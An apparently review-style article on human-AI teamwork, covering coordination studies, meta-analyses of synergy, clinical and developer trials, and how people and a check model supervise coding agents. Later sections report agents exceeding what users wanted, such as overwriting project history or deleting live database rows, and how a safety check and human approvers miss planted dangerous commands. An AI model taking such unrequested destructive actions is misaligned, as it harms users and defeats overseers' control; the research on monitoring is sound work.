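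Designers can also reduce the need for prediction. *Before the Pull Request*, published in June 2026, presents a system where agents record which tasks they have claimed. The share of finished work that repeated a teammate's task fell from 78% to zero, and the number of different tasks completed per round more than tripled. *Verifying Coordination in Parallel Coding Agents*, from October 2026, proposes planning ahead by giving each agent a separate part of the code and deciding the order in which to merge the results. This works only if the planner correctly predicts which code each task will touch and the agents stay within their limits. It also needs someone who can see all the requests, which Mediratta and colleagues consider impractical when thousands of developers share a codebase.

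### Levels of reasoning

Two partners who each try to predict the other can get stuck. Economists describe this kind of reasoning in levels and call the approach level-k reasoning. Suppose a person and an agent have to put out a fire with a hydrant and an extinguisher. Each can fetch one tool, and the hydrant is closer to both of them.

- At level 0, a player ignores the partner and fetches the nearer tool, the hydrant.
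- At level 1, a player assumes that the partner is at level 0, leaves the hydrant to the partner and fetches the extinguisher.
- At level 2, a player assumes that the partner is at level 1 and will fetch the extinguisher, so the player fetches the hydrant.

Two level-0 players both go for the hydrant, and two level-1 players both go for the extinguisher. The pair succeeds when one player is exactly one level above the other, so reasoning further ahead helps only if the partner is at the level the agent assumes.

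*On the Utility of Accounting for Human Beliefs about AI Intention* (Yu, Kasumba and colleagues, 2024) uses a fire like this to explain why an agent should consider what people believe about it. If the agent assumes that the person will go for the hydrant whatever the agent does, it has to make the long trip to the extinguisher, and the slower of the two needs 12 steps. If the person watches the agent and adjusts, the agent can signal its plan by setting off towards the hydrant and let the person fetch the extinguisher, and the slower of the two then needs only 9 steps.

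To build such an agent, Yu and colleagues first needed a realistic level-0 model. They recorded 190 people playing a grid game and trained a behaviour-cloned model on their moves. It predicted 79% of new players' moves, compared with 45% for a model in which everyone took the shortest path. They then modelled a person who watches the agent, assumes it moves like the behaviour-cloned model, and uses Bayes' rule to infer where it is going.

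In a second experiment, 300 people watched recorded moves and guessed which goal each player was heading for. When the agent took the shortest path, people were right only 55–60% of the time, slightly better than chance. Yu and colleagues also trained agents that earned a bonus when the belief model inferred their goal correctly. People found these agents' goals easier to guess, especially when the belief model was based on real behaviour rather than shortest paths.

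The last experiment paired each of 400 people with one of five agents. Each player could reach two of four goals, and the pair scored if both reached the same kind of goal without colliding. The agent that took people's beliefs into account scored significantly higher than all the others, including a Fictitious Co-Play agent and one that had trained with the cloned player (p < .0001 against the clone-trained agent). But in simulations where the simulated person ignored the agent, it did worse than the clone-trained agent (0.58 versus 0.63). Its advantage with real people is evidence that many of them were watching the agent and adapting. The grid was small and the games were short, and Yu and colleagues note that people may interpret an agent differently once they are used to it.

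*Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind* (Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez, 2025) shows what can happen when the model of the lower level is less accurate. In its task, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building. Sometimes they save more people by going together, and sometimes by splitting up. The agents use instance-based learning, a theory in which people choose by recalling past outcomes, giving more weight to recent and similar cases. One type of agent ignores its partner, like a level-0 player. The other assumes its partner is the first type, predicts the partner's choice and responds to it.

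In simulations, mixed pairs did best, particularly when the two partners had to split up. That advantage disappeared in an experiment with 194 people. On a scale from the worst possible result to the best, teams averaged 0.64 with the predicting agent and 0.65 with the one that ignored its partner, compared with 0.54 for a random partner and 0.86 for an ideal one. The experiment even favoured the predicting agent, because people never saw their partner's choices and so had little chance to reason about them.

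The predicting agent matched at most 65% of people's choices in a task with only two options. When Seow and colleagues fitted the model to each person, it matched 80% by the fifth block of three trials. Simulations that replayed people's recorded choices showed some of the expected benefit when the pair had to split up. But the model was fitted to games each person had already completed, and the recorded choices could not change in response to a better partner. To get this benefit in practice, an agent would have to learn the model settings for each person while working with them.

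### Mutual theory of mind in a shared kitchen

When a person and an agent each model the other, researchers call this mutual theory of mind. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) studied it in *Mutual Theory of Mind in Human-AI Collaboration*. A person and an agent worked together in a ring-shaped burger kitchen, filling a stream of orders before the orders expired. The agent ran on GPT-4o mini, a small language model. In one version, a "theory of mind" module regularly wrote a short description of the person's habits and plans, which the agent used to choose its actions and messages. The other version lacked this module.

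Each participant played three games with each version. The researchers also divided participants into four groups by who could send messages: both sides, only the agent, only the person, or neither. Of the 80 participants, 68 provided usable data. The table gives the average of each person's best score.

| Who could send messages | Without the module | With the module |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 163.8 | 165.0 |
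| Only the agent | 168.5 | 169.7 |
| Only the person | 175.6 | 168.5 |
| Neither | 177.2 | 180.8 |

The module made no significant difference to the score, but people felt that the agent with the module understood them better (p < .001). The effect was modest, at about a third of a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.34). People based this judgment mostly on what the agent did, such as taking on jobs that complemented theirs.

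Teams in which the person and the agent could both send messages scored lowest. People said writing messages took time away from cooking, and most of those who could write sent fewer than one per game on average. Those who received messages from the agent found them hard to follow while playing. These results come from a fast game in which both players could see everything. A programmer reviewing a plan has more time to read, and the plan may contain facts that the programmer cannot see in the code.

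Before people played with the agent, Zhang and colleagues paired it with a rule-based program, and the module raised the average score from 115.5 to 136 over ten games. As in the study by Seow and colleagues, the advantage with an artificial partner did not carry over to people. This may be because people adapted to both versions of the agent and made up for what the simpler one lacked, which the program could not do.

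### Is it theory of mind?

*When Researchers Say Mental Model/Theory of Mind of AI* (Yin, Zahmat Doost and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers who credit an AI system with theory of mind are really describing its ability to predict behaviour. People learn to understand others through physical and emotional experience, starting in childhood, whereas a language model reproduces patterns from text about minds. A model can therefore pass a theory-of-mind test designed for children without having the ability the test was meant to detect.

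Yin and colleagues also doubt that theory-of-mind tests predict how a system will behave with a partner. In most of these tests, the model reads a short story about other people and says what one of them believes, so it never has to respond to anyone. The researchers cite a test of GPT-4, now an old model, which answered about 90% of theory-of-mind questions correctly but predicted behaviour correctly only about half the time. They would rather study how a person and a system change each other's behaviour as they work together.

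The first objection changes little in the design of a partner model. The Bayesian update needs only the probability that a certain type of partner would take a certain action. It works equally well whether the partner is a person, a language model or a rule-based program, and whether or not the agent running it understands anything. A designer can include a hidden variable called "belief" because the variable improves predictions, as with the walker who has not seen the puddle, without claiming that the agent understands what a belief is.

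The second objection affects how designers should test their agents. Goel and colleagues found that two agents with almost equally accurate estimates behaved quite differently, which a test of the estimates alone would have missed. The agent has to work with a partner who can change course, so the test also has to record what the agent does next.

Yin and colleagues suggest that pretending an AI system has theory of mind may hinder collaboration. The kitchen study they cite does not show this. Scores fell when messages went both ways, not when the agent had the theory-of-mind module, and participants did not know which agent had the module.

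The kitchen study does suggest a different risk, because people felt better understood by an agent that did not help them score more. Feeling understood is therefore poor evidence that an agent has an accurate model of its partner, and a programmer who feels understood might stop spelling out constraints that the agent cannot know. Rodriguez, Logan and Thangarajah (2026) propose in *Towards AI-Sympathy Using Agents* that a system should also model its own limits and tell people about them, as when a rescue drone warns its team that dust has made its object detection less accurate. They have not tested the idea, but such warnings would give people a better basis for judging an agent than how well it seems to understand them.

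## Do people and AI do better together than either alone?

Most of the game experiments compared one agent with another, but deciding whether a person and an AI should share a job also requires comparing the pair with each of them working alone. Augmentation means that a person does better with AI than without it. Synergy is harder to achieve because the pair has to do better than either does alone. In AssistanceZero's house-building game, only the person could see the plan, so the assistant could not have done the job alone and any augmentation was also synergy. When an AI can do the whole job, a person can gain a lot from its help and still do worse than the AI would have done alone.

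Some experiments measure accuracy, others time or the quality of an essay. To compare them, researchers use Hedges' g, which expresses the difference between two groups in units of the spread within them:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s.

M₁ and M₂ are the groups' average scores, s is their pooled standard deviation, and J is a factor slightly below 1 that corrects a bias in small samples. If people alone average 60 points with a standard deviation of 10, and people with AI average 65, g is about 0.5. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one.

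### Two meta-analyses

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, present a meta-analysis (a statistical summary of many experiments) that AI agents carry out and update as new studies appear. It covers peer-reviewed experiments that report how well people did both with generative AI and alone. The agents started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, and followed citations to and from every paper that qualified. By 26 October 2026 they had found 15,495 records. One model screened the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read those whose full text it could find, accepted 420 and extracted 1,955 effect sizes, one for each combination of experiment, condition and outcome measure.

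The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage and had a model from a different company check random samples of the same size. That model agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the decisions on full papers, and it found no incorrect mean, standard deviation or sample size. These checks are small for such a long chain of automated steps, in which a paper wrongly rejected early never reaches the later steps.

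People with AI did clearly better than people alone, with a pooled g of 0.53. Only 171 of the effect sizes came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse than the better of the people alone and the AI alone, with a g of −0.35. The table compares these results with those of *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), an earlier meta-analysis by the same three researchers that covered mostly older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers.

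| | 2024 meta-analysis | 2026 meta-analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, g (95% confidence interval) | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Synergy, g (95% confidence interval) | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18) |
| Evidence on synergy | 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments | 171 effect sizes from 54 experiments |
| Heterogeneity of synergy results (I²) | 97.7% | 93.8% |

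The two sets have few studies in common, so their agreement is good evidence that pairing a person with an AI does not by itself produce synergy. The lower synergy figure in 2026 is not evidence that teams have got worse, because its confidence interval overlaps with the earlier one.

I² estimates how much of the variation between results comes from real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Here it is over 90%, so we can infer little about any particular job from the average. The experiments differ in their tasks, AI systems and participants, and some pairs did much better than either partner while others did much worse. A hospital deciding whether its radiologists should use a certain program will learn more from a trial with its own scans than from a pooled figure of −0.35.

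The synergy result also depends somewhat on the analysis. When Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight experiments with unusual results, g shrank from −0.35 to −0.20 but stayed clearly negative. The baseline is also slightly too demanding, because each experiment compares the pair with whichever partner scored higher. If the two are about equally good, the higher score will partly be luck. A different weakness of the augmentation result is that smaller experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished.

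### When pairs do better

In the 2024 meta-analysis, the result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. When people alone outperformed the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI alone was better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Augmentation showed the opposite pattern in both analyses, because people gain most from an AI that is better than they are. A study that reports only augmentation can therefore look most successful on tasks where the person adds little.

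In the 2024 data, decision tasks, in which people chose from a fixed set of options, showed a loss (g = −0.27). Creation tasks, such as writing text or making images, showed a gain of 0.19, but with only 34 effect sizes, this could have been due to chance. The difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Part of it may be due to the relative strength of people and AI, because in the 2026 data the AI outperformed people mainly in decision tasks, while the two performed about equally well in creation tasks.

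In more than 95% of the systems in the 2024 analysis, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Only three experiments gave the person and the AI separate parts of the task, and their average gain of 0.22 was not statistically significant. The 2026 data include more teams that divided the work, and these showed more synergy than the other teams (p = .031). However, Vaccaro and colleagues tested many factors one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, so a few results like this would turn up by chance. They recommend controlled experiments to test whether dividing the work causes the improvement.

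### Why good advice may not produce a good team

Suppose a person and an AI judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The AI gets 900 right and the person gets 800. If their errors are independent, the person is right on 80 of the AI's 100 errors, and both are wrong on the other 20. Someone who picked the right answer whenever either gave it would get 980 right, or 98%.

But the person doesn't know which answer is right. The two disagree on 260 cases, and the AI is right in 180 of them. If the person chose at random, they would get half of the 260 right, for a total of 850 correct answers, or 85%. This is better than the person alone and worse than the AI alone, the same pattern the meta-analyses found on average.

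People and AI often make errors on the same cases, because a blurred scan is hard for both a radiologist and a program. If the person is right on only a fifth of the AI's errors, even a perfect choice between their answers every time would raise the score no higher than 920, or 92%. The two would then disagree on 140 cases, and the AI would be right in 120 of them.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this overlap as a correlation, which is 0 in the first version of the example and 0.5 in the second. Using a standard statistical model of confidence, they derive a threshold for the correlation above which no rule that combines the two answers and each partner's confidence can beat the better partner. The value of that threshold is less certain, because it is higher for more accurate partners in their formula, but they write that more accurate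 partners need less correlated errors, which implies a lower threshold. The limit does not apply to discussions in which the partners reach an answer that neither had at first.

Below that limit, the result depends on the person's overrides, meaning the cases where the person rejects the AI's answer:

team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases fixed − share of cases spoiled.

Overriding the AI fixes a case if the AI was wrong and introduces an error if it was right. In the version with overlapping errors, suppose the person overrides the AI on 30 of the 140 disagreements. The team beats the AI only if more than 15 of those overrides are correct. If the person picked the 30 at random, about four would be correct and the score would fall from 900 to about 879. A person who knows only that the AI is usually better does best never to override it. To improve on the AI, the person needs a good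 enough model of it to recognise when it is likely to be wrong.

### What happened in seven clinical studies

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves general conditions for synergy based on this balance, then examines data from seven clinical studies. In each study, medical professionals made a diagnosis, saw the AI's answer and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in all but the spinal X-ray and colorectal studies. The last two columns, calculated from the published counts, show how many of the AI's errors the professionals corrected in their final decisions and how many of its correct answers they replaced with wrong ones.

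| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Clinicians with AI | Fixed | Spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee lesions on MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 203 | 249 |
| Heartbeat patterns | 59% | 70% | 66% | 72 | 102 |
| Gastrointestinal bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 414 | 702 |
| Small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 339 | 360 |
| Spinal fractures on X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 55 | 25 |
| Ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 546 | 360 |
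| Colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 1,199 | 424 |

Clinicians working with the AI outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone in three tasks, and in all three the clinicians alone were more accurate than the AI. This pattern fits the 2024 meta-analysis. The largest gain, on spinal X-rays, was measured with only seven orthopaedists and 12 images.

In the knee study, the radiologist and the AI were both wrong at first in only 83 of 1,548 diagnoses. Choosing the correct answer whenever either of them had it would have given about 95% accuracy, so overlapping errors do not explain why the team reached only 77%. In 284 diagnoses, the radiologist was wrong at first and the AI was right, but the radiologist switched to the correct answer in only 46.

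In the four studies without synergy, the teams lost more by ignoring good advice from the AI than by following bad advice. Clinicians who were right while the AI was wrong kept their answer 85–91% of the time, but those who were wrong while the AI was right switched only 16–41% of the time. These counts, from Campagner and colleagues, suggest a different problem from the "dominance trap" they describe, in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Clinicians may have ignored good advice partly because the procedure had them commit to a diagnosis first, which can make people reluctant to abandon it.

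### How people learn when to trust an AI

In one experiment from the 2024 meta-analysis, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake and classified images of birds, with help from an AI that was 73% accurate at both tasks. On the reviews, people were 55% accurate alone and 69% accurate with the AI, which was worse than the AI alone. On the birds, they were 81% accurate alone and 90% accurate with the AI, which was better than either alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI.

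People also need what Campagner and colleagues call a "theory of machine", a practical sense of what the AI does well and how it tends to fail. Most experiments give them little chance to develop one. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, reviewed the 74 papers behind the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical study had one session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only ten of the 74 papers included feedback on which answers were correct.

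Synergy tended to be positive (g = 0.30) when the AI explained its answers and people also learned the correct ones. It was clearly negative (g = −0.31) when people got explanations but no feedback. An explanation can make a wrong answer more convincing, and without feedback people never find out that it misled them. The evidence is tentative because the positive figure comes from 24 effect sizes, its interval includes zero (−0.18 to 0.48), and none of the studies compared people with and without feedback in the same experiment. Studies that give feedback may differ from the rest in other ways.

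People can learn from feedback only if it arrives soon enough and the AI's failures follow a pattern. A programmer finds out within minutes that a test has failed, but a doctor may wait months to learn whether a diagnosis was right. The AI can also change in the meantime. *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, 2026) points out that researchers know little about whether synergy survives an update to the AI. A new version may be more accurate overall but fail on cases where the old one was reliable, which would make the person's experience misleading.

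Developers can also model the person's mistakes. If the person in the earlier example is right 80% of the time, and an AI is right only 85% of the time but makes all its errors on cases the person gets right, always choosing the right one would score 100%. That compares with 92% for the more accurate AI, whose errors overlap with the person's. Campagner and colleagues describe earlier research on training such complementary systems, which leave some cases to the person. These systems need to predict when the person is likely to be right, so they need a model of the person's skill.

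### An inventory game where the team won

In a classroom experiment reported in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), 69 people played a game in which they had to order stock before knowing how much customers would buy. Unsold stock cost money to store, and some orders arrived late or never. A standard formula recommended an order size based on past demand. In some versions of the game, a language model could adjust that recommendation using information such as the season and the type of product. The table gives the average profit on a normalised scale.

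| Who decides | Average profit |
|---|---|
| The formula alone | 0.376 |
| A person, advised by the formula | 0.466 |
| The language model, advised by the formula | 0.482 |
| The language model, with a person giving guidance every four rounds | 0.464 |
| A person, advised by the language model | 0.534 |

The best arrangement showed a person the language model's recommendation and reasoning before each order, and it beat the best alternative by 0.052. People helped most when the language model had misread the situation, for instance by failing to detect that an order had been lost. When they could only give general guidance every few rounds, the team did no better than the language model alone. They seem to have helped by correcting particular orders, which they could do only if they were in the loop for each one.

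An average gain could also arise if weaker players copied the AI and stronger ones ignored it, without anyone beating both their own unaided score and the AI's. Baek and colleagues tested for this even though nobody played the same game twice. Suppose 70% of people working with the AI exceed a score that the AI alone does not reach, but only 30% of people working without it do. Then at least 40% must have done better with the AI than they or the AI would have done alone. By this reasoning, at least 30–60% of participants benefited in this way, depending on the game.

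The experiment had only three game scenarios, and the people working "alone" still had the formula's advice. The wider study used language models such as Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and a stronger model might detect lost orders without human help. Still, people and AI did better together than either did alone, even though the AI alone averaged higher than people with the formula. The 2024 meta-analysis generally found losses from combining the two when the AI was the stronger performer.

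### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial on real work, run at METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in open-source projects that they had worked on for an average of five years. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and each task was then randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

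In the trial, the developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterward they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts 38%. The trial is an example of AI making people slower than they would have been without it, though it did not test synergy because the AI never worked alone. It also shows that people can use an AI for months and still misjudge how much it helps them. Developers who wrongly believe the AI saves time have no reason to stop using it on the tasks where it slows them down.

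Those AI tools are now well out of date. In February, METR (2026) published results from a second trial with 57 developers, ten of whom had taken part in the first. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both ranges include zero, so AI may have made no difference.

METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30–50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, and developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. The missing tasks were probably the ones where AI helps most,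 so the real speed-up is likely larger than the trial found.

Surveys are easier to run than trials, but the first trial showed how wrong people's estimates of their own gains can be. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can rise more than value because AI makes it quick to build things that hardly matter, such as an interactive dashboard for a researcher's data. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could check the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

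Another option is to give everyone the same task. In a pilot described in METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people had eight hours to speed up a program for training a model. Those with Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with the older Claude Opus 4.6 did in eight. This design avoids the problem of missing tasks, but everyone in the pilot had an AI, so it doesn't measure how much either model adds to a person working alone.

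AI may also raise a company's output by less than it speeds up individual workers. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made developers more productive at writing code, but the firms' software output rose by less. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of code changes needed revision. A trial that times individual developers would miss most of this extra work because colleagues do it.

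### When accuracy is not enough

Ferrario and colleagues argue that synergy should not be the only standard for a team of people and AI. It is a relative measure, so a clinician and a program that are each right 55% of the time achieve synergy by being right 58% of the time together, which is still poor. A team can also improve on average while making more errors for a particular group of patients. Synergy also doesn't account for the resources a team uses. If a doctor spends twice as long on each scan to gain half a percentage point, the extra time might be better spent on other patients. And since measuring synergy requires knowing the right answers, a doctor can't use it to decide whose judgement to follow on the case at hand.

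Responsibility can be a reason to keep a person in the loop even without synergy. Laws may require a doctor to sign a diagnosis, and a company may want somebody to answer for a command that could delete its data. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that augmentation, meaning how much the AI improves the person's decisions, is the more useful measure where legal, ethical or safety concerns rule out full automation. Negative synergy in such a job is not a reason to remove the person, but it does show that the current way of combining the person's and the AI's judgements loses some of the AI's accuracy.

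People's skills can also change over a longer period than these experiments cover. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) discusses a study of experienced endoscopists, who look for growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. After their clinics introduced AI, they found such growths in 22.4% of the examinations they did without it, down from 28.4% before. They may have lost some skill. However, the study followed only 19 endoscopists, the patients examined before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the detection of advanced growths did not fall significantly.

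If AI does weaken people's skills, it will also weaken the team. Suppose the AI gets 100 cases wrong. A person who would once have got 80 of those cases right, but would now get only 40 right, can fix at most half as many of the AI's errors. The team's accuracy may not fall at first, particularly if the AI improves at the same time, so the loss might go unnoticed until the AI fails or the person has to work without it.

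## What do people catch when they supervise agents at work?

Factories and airlines faced fading human skills long before AI agents existed. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described plants where computers had taken over routine control. The human operator still had to watch the automatic system and take over when it failed. Bainbridge argued that automation makes both tasks harder, and that the problem grows as the machines improve.

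Taking over depends on skills that fade without use. An experienced operator can move a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a novice overshoots and has to keep correcting. Someone who has only watched for a long time may perform like the novice. The operator also needs to know what the process has been doing. People who ran plants by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process, but an emergency leaves no time for that.

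Bainbridge cited experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot pay effective attention for more than about half an hour to a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check every decision of a computer that works faster and considers more than they do, so they can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to step in, may need the most investment in operator training.

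A programmer who supervises a coding agent has some advantages over a plant operator. The programmer can usually take time to read the code, and can run tests to see whether it works. But a programmer can lose track of a session in much the same way. In Claude Code's auto mode, a model checks the agent's actions, and if it blocks three in a row or twenty in one session, the software goes back to asking the user to approve actions. The user then has to make decisions about a session that is already going wrong, perhaps without having followed it.

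### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reported how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users. A turn is the stretch of work from when the agent starts until it stops.

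Experienced users had therefore moved from approving each action towards monitoring the agent and interrupting it. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, since people who approve each action in advance have little reason to interrupt. The interruptions suggest that at least some experienced users are watching. However, The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that even experienced users let more than 90% of turns run without stepping in.

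The interruption rate does not show how many mistakes people catch. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by cause. In 32%, people supplied missing technical context or a correction, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In another 7%, people already had enough help to carry on alone. Anthropic does not list stopping a dangerous action among the common reasons, though some of the corrections may have stopped one. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and interventions can fall because the agent makes fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

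Claude stopped to ask questions more often than people interrupted it, and the gap widened on harder tasks. It asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of its stops) or to gather test results and other diagnostic information (21%). It also stopped to clarify vague requests (13%) and to get approval for an action (11%).

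These questions can catch a misunderstanding before it does damage, but only if the agent is uncertain. An agent that has confidently misread the user's goal, like the office assistant that misinterpreted the manager's habit, will not ask. Anthropic also cautions that Claude may ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

Anthropic also examined agents that other companies had built on its models, and found that people were less involved in more complex tasks. People had some involvement in 87% of the actions in the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% of those in the most complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude made the estimates and sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

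### The planted command

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment that planted a dangerous action, because researchers need to know which actions are dangerous to measure what people catch. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study in a specially built test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran.

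Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode's check blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how often only one of the two caught the command, so we can calculate how often both did and how often neither did.

| | Check blocked the command | Check allowed the command |
|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 |

Requiring commands to pass both the tester and the check would have stopped 943 of them, only six more than the check alone. The testers refused about 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it missed. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but the pattern resembles the overlapping errors that limit teams of people and AI in diagnosis.

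The testers also got worse as they went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session but only about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The check's performance did not change. Tiredness could explain the decline. Habit could too, since someone who has approved 50 harmless commands has good reason to expect the next to be harmless. Anthropic does not say whether the dangerous command appeared at a random point. If it did not, the testers who had seen 50 prompts may have differed from the others, for example by clicking faster from the start.

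### What this would mean over a year

Suppose a programmer gets 200 permission prompts a day and one command in 1,000 is dangerous. Neither figure comes from the experiment. Over 250 working days, the programmer would see 50,000 prompts, 50 of them for dangerous commands. At the testers' average rate, the programmer would approve about 43 of those 50. At the testers' rate after 50 prompts, that would rise to 47 or 48. A check that blocked 89% of dangerous commands would let five or six through.

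To catch every dangerous command, the programmer would have to read each prompt carefully. At 15 seconds per prompt, that would take 50 minutes a day, or just over four hours for each dangerous command. Skimming may be a sensible use of time on most days, even though one missed command could delete a database.

Approval is also weak evidence that a command is safe. According to Anthropic, Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. If they approve safe commands at about that rate, and dangerous ones as often as the testers did (86.4%), then the probability that an approved command is dangerous is

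(0.001 × 0.864) / (0.001 × 0.864 + 0.999 × 0.97) ≈ 0.00089.

The approval lowered the risk from 1 in 1,000 to about 0.89 in 1,000. The estimate is rough because it combines ordinary users with paid testers. Still, a system that treats every approval as informed consent has a poor model of the person giving it.

The 97% approval rate does not by itself prove that people are careless. If only one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a reviewer who refused every dangerous command and nothing else would approve 99.9%. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with plans, which users reject 39% of the time. People evidently engage more with plans, but a programmer may reject a plan because it uses the wrong library or solves the wrong problem, so the two percentages do not measure attention to the same thing.

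Settings files show more clearly that people avoid the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active terminal users had written a rule that let certain shell commands run without approval. Nearly all of them had a rule broad enough to let the agent run almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed altogether.

### How far to trust the experiment

The testers were working on a staged project and had nothing of their own to lose, so they may have read less carefully than a programmer whose company's data is at risk. But they also knew someone was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. The experiment therefore does not give a reliable rate for programmers working on their own code.

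Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result, because it sells agents that are more useful when they can work for hours without stopping. It ran the experiment before making auto mode the default and published it in the announcement of that change. The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for modest bias in the design to explain, but an outside group could usefully repeat the test with people working on their own projects.

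A check that blocked every command would have scored 100%, so the 89% should be read alongside the rate of wrong blocks. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an earlier Anthropic post from March, reports that the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions by the company's own staff. At 200 actions a day, that is slightly less than one wrong block a day. Claude can usually find another way to proceed, so most wrong blocks do little harm.

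The same post reports a weaker result on real mistakes. The check missed 17% of 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. These actions may be harder to catch than the planted commands because they look like reasonable attempts to finish the job. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" has asked for a tidier set of proposed code changes, but has not agreed to let Claude overwrite the project's history.

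Anthropic has since strengthened the check. Some evidence from real use is consistent with the experiment. Between May and June, the company had a model grade Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own modes and may have used them for different kinds of work. The figures cover only flagged sessions, so they do not show how common such harm is overall.

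The software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but points out that it still missed 11% of the planted commands. Anthropic wrote in March that switching to auto mode is arguably a step back for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The experiment shows that auto mode's check beat typical reviewers in a long series of prompts, but it did not compare the check with an expert who has time to examine one important change.

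### Does overseeing agents wear people down?

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that "oversight degrades the overseer", and that the damage goes beyond lapses of attention. An agent produces plans, commands and explanations faster than anyone can read them, so its user takes shortcuts. In one study they cite, experienced developers trusted an agent to follow its plan and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. As users do less of the work themselves, they lose the skills they need to judge it, and newcomers may never acquire those skills.

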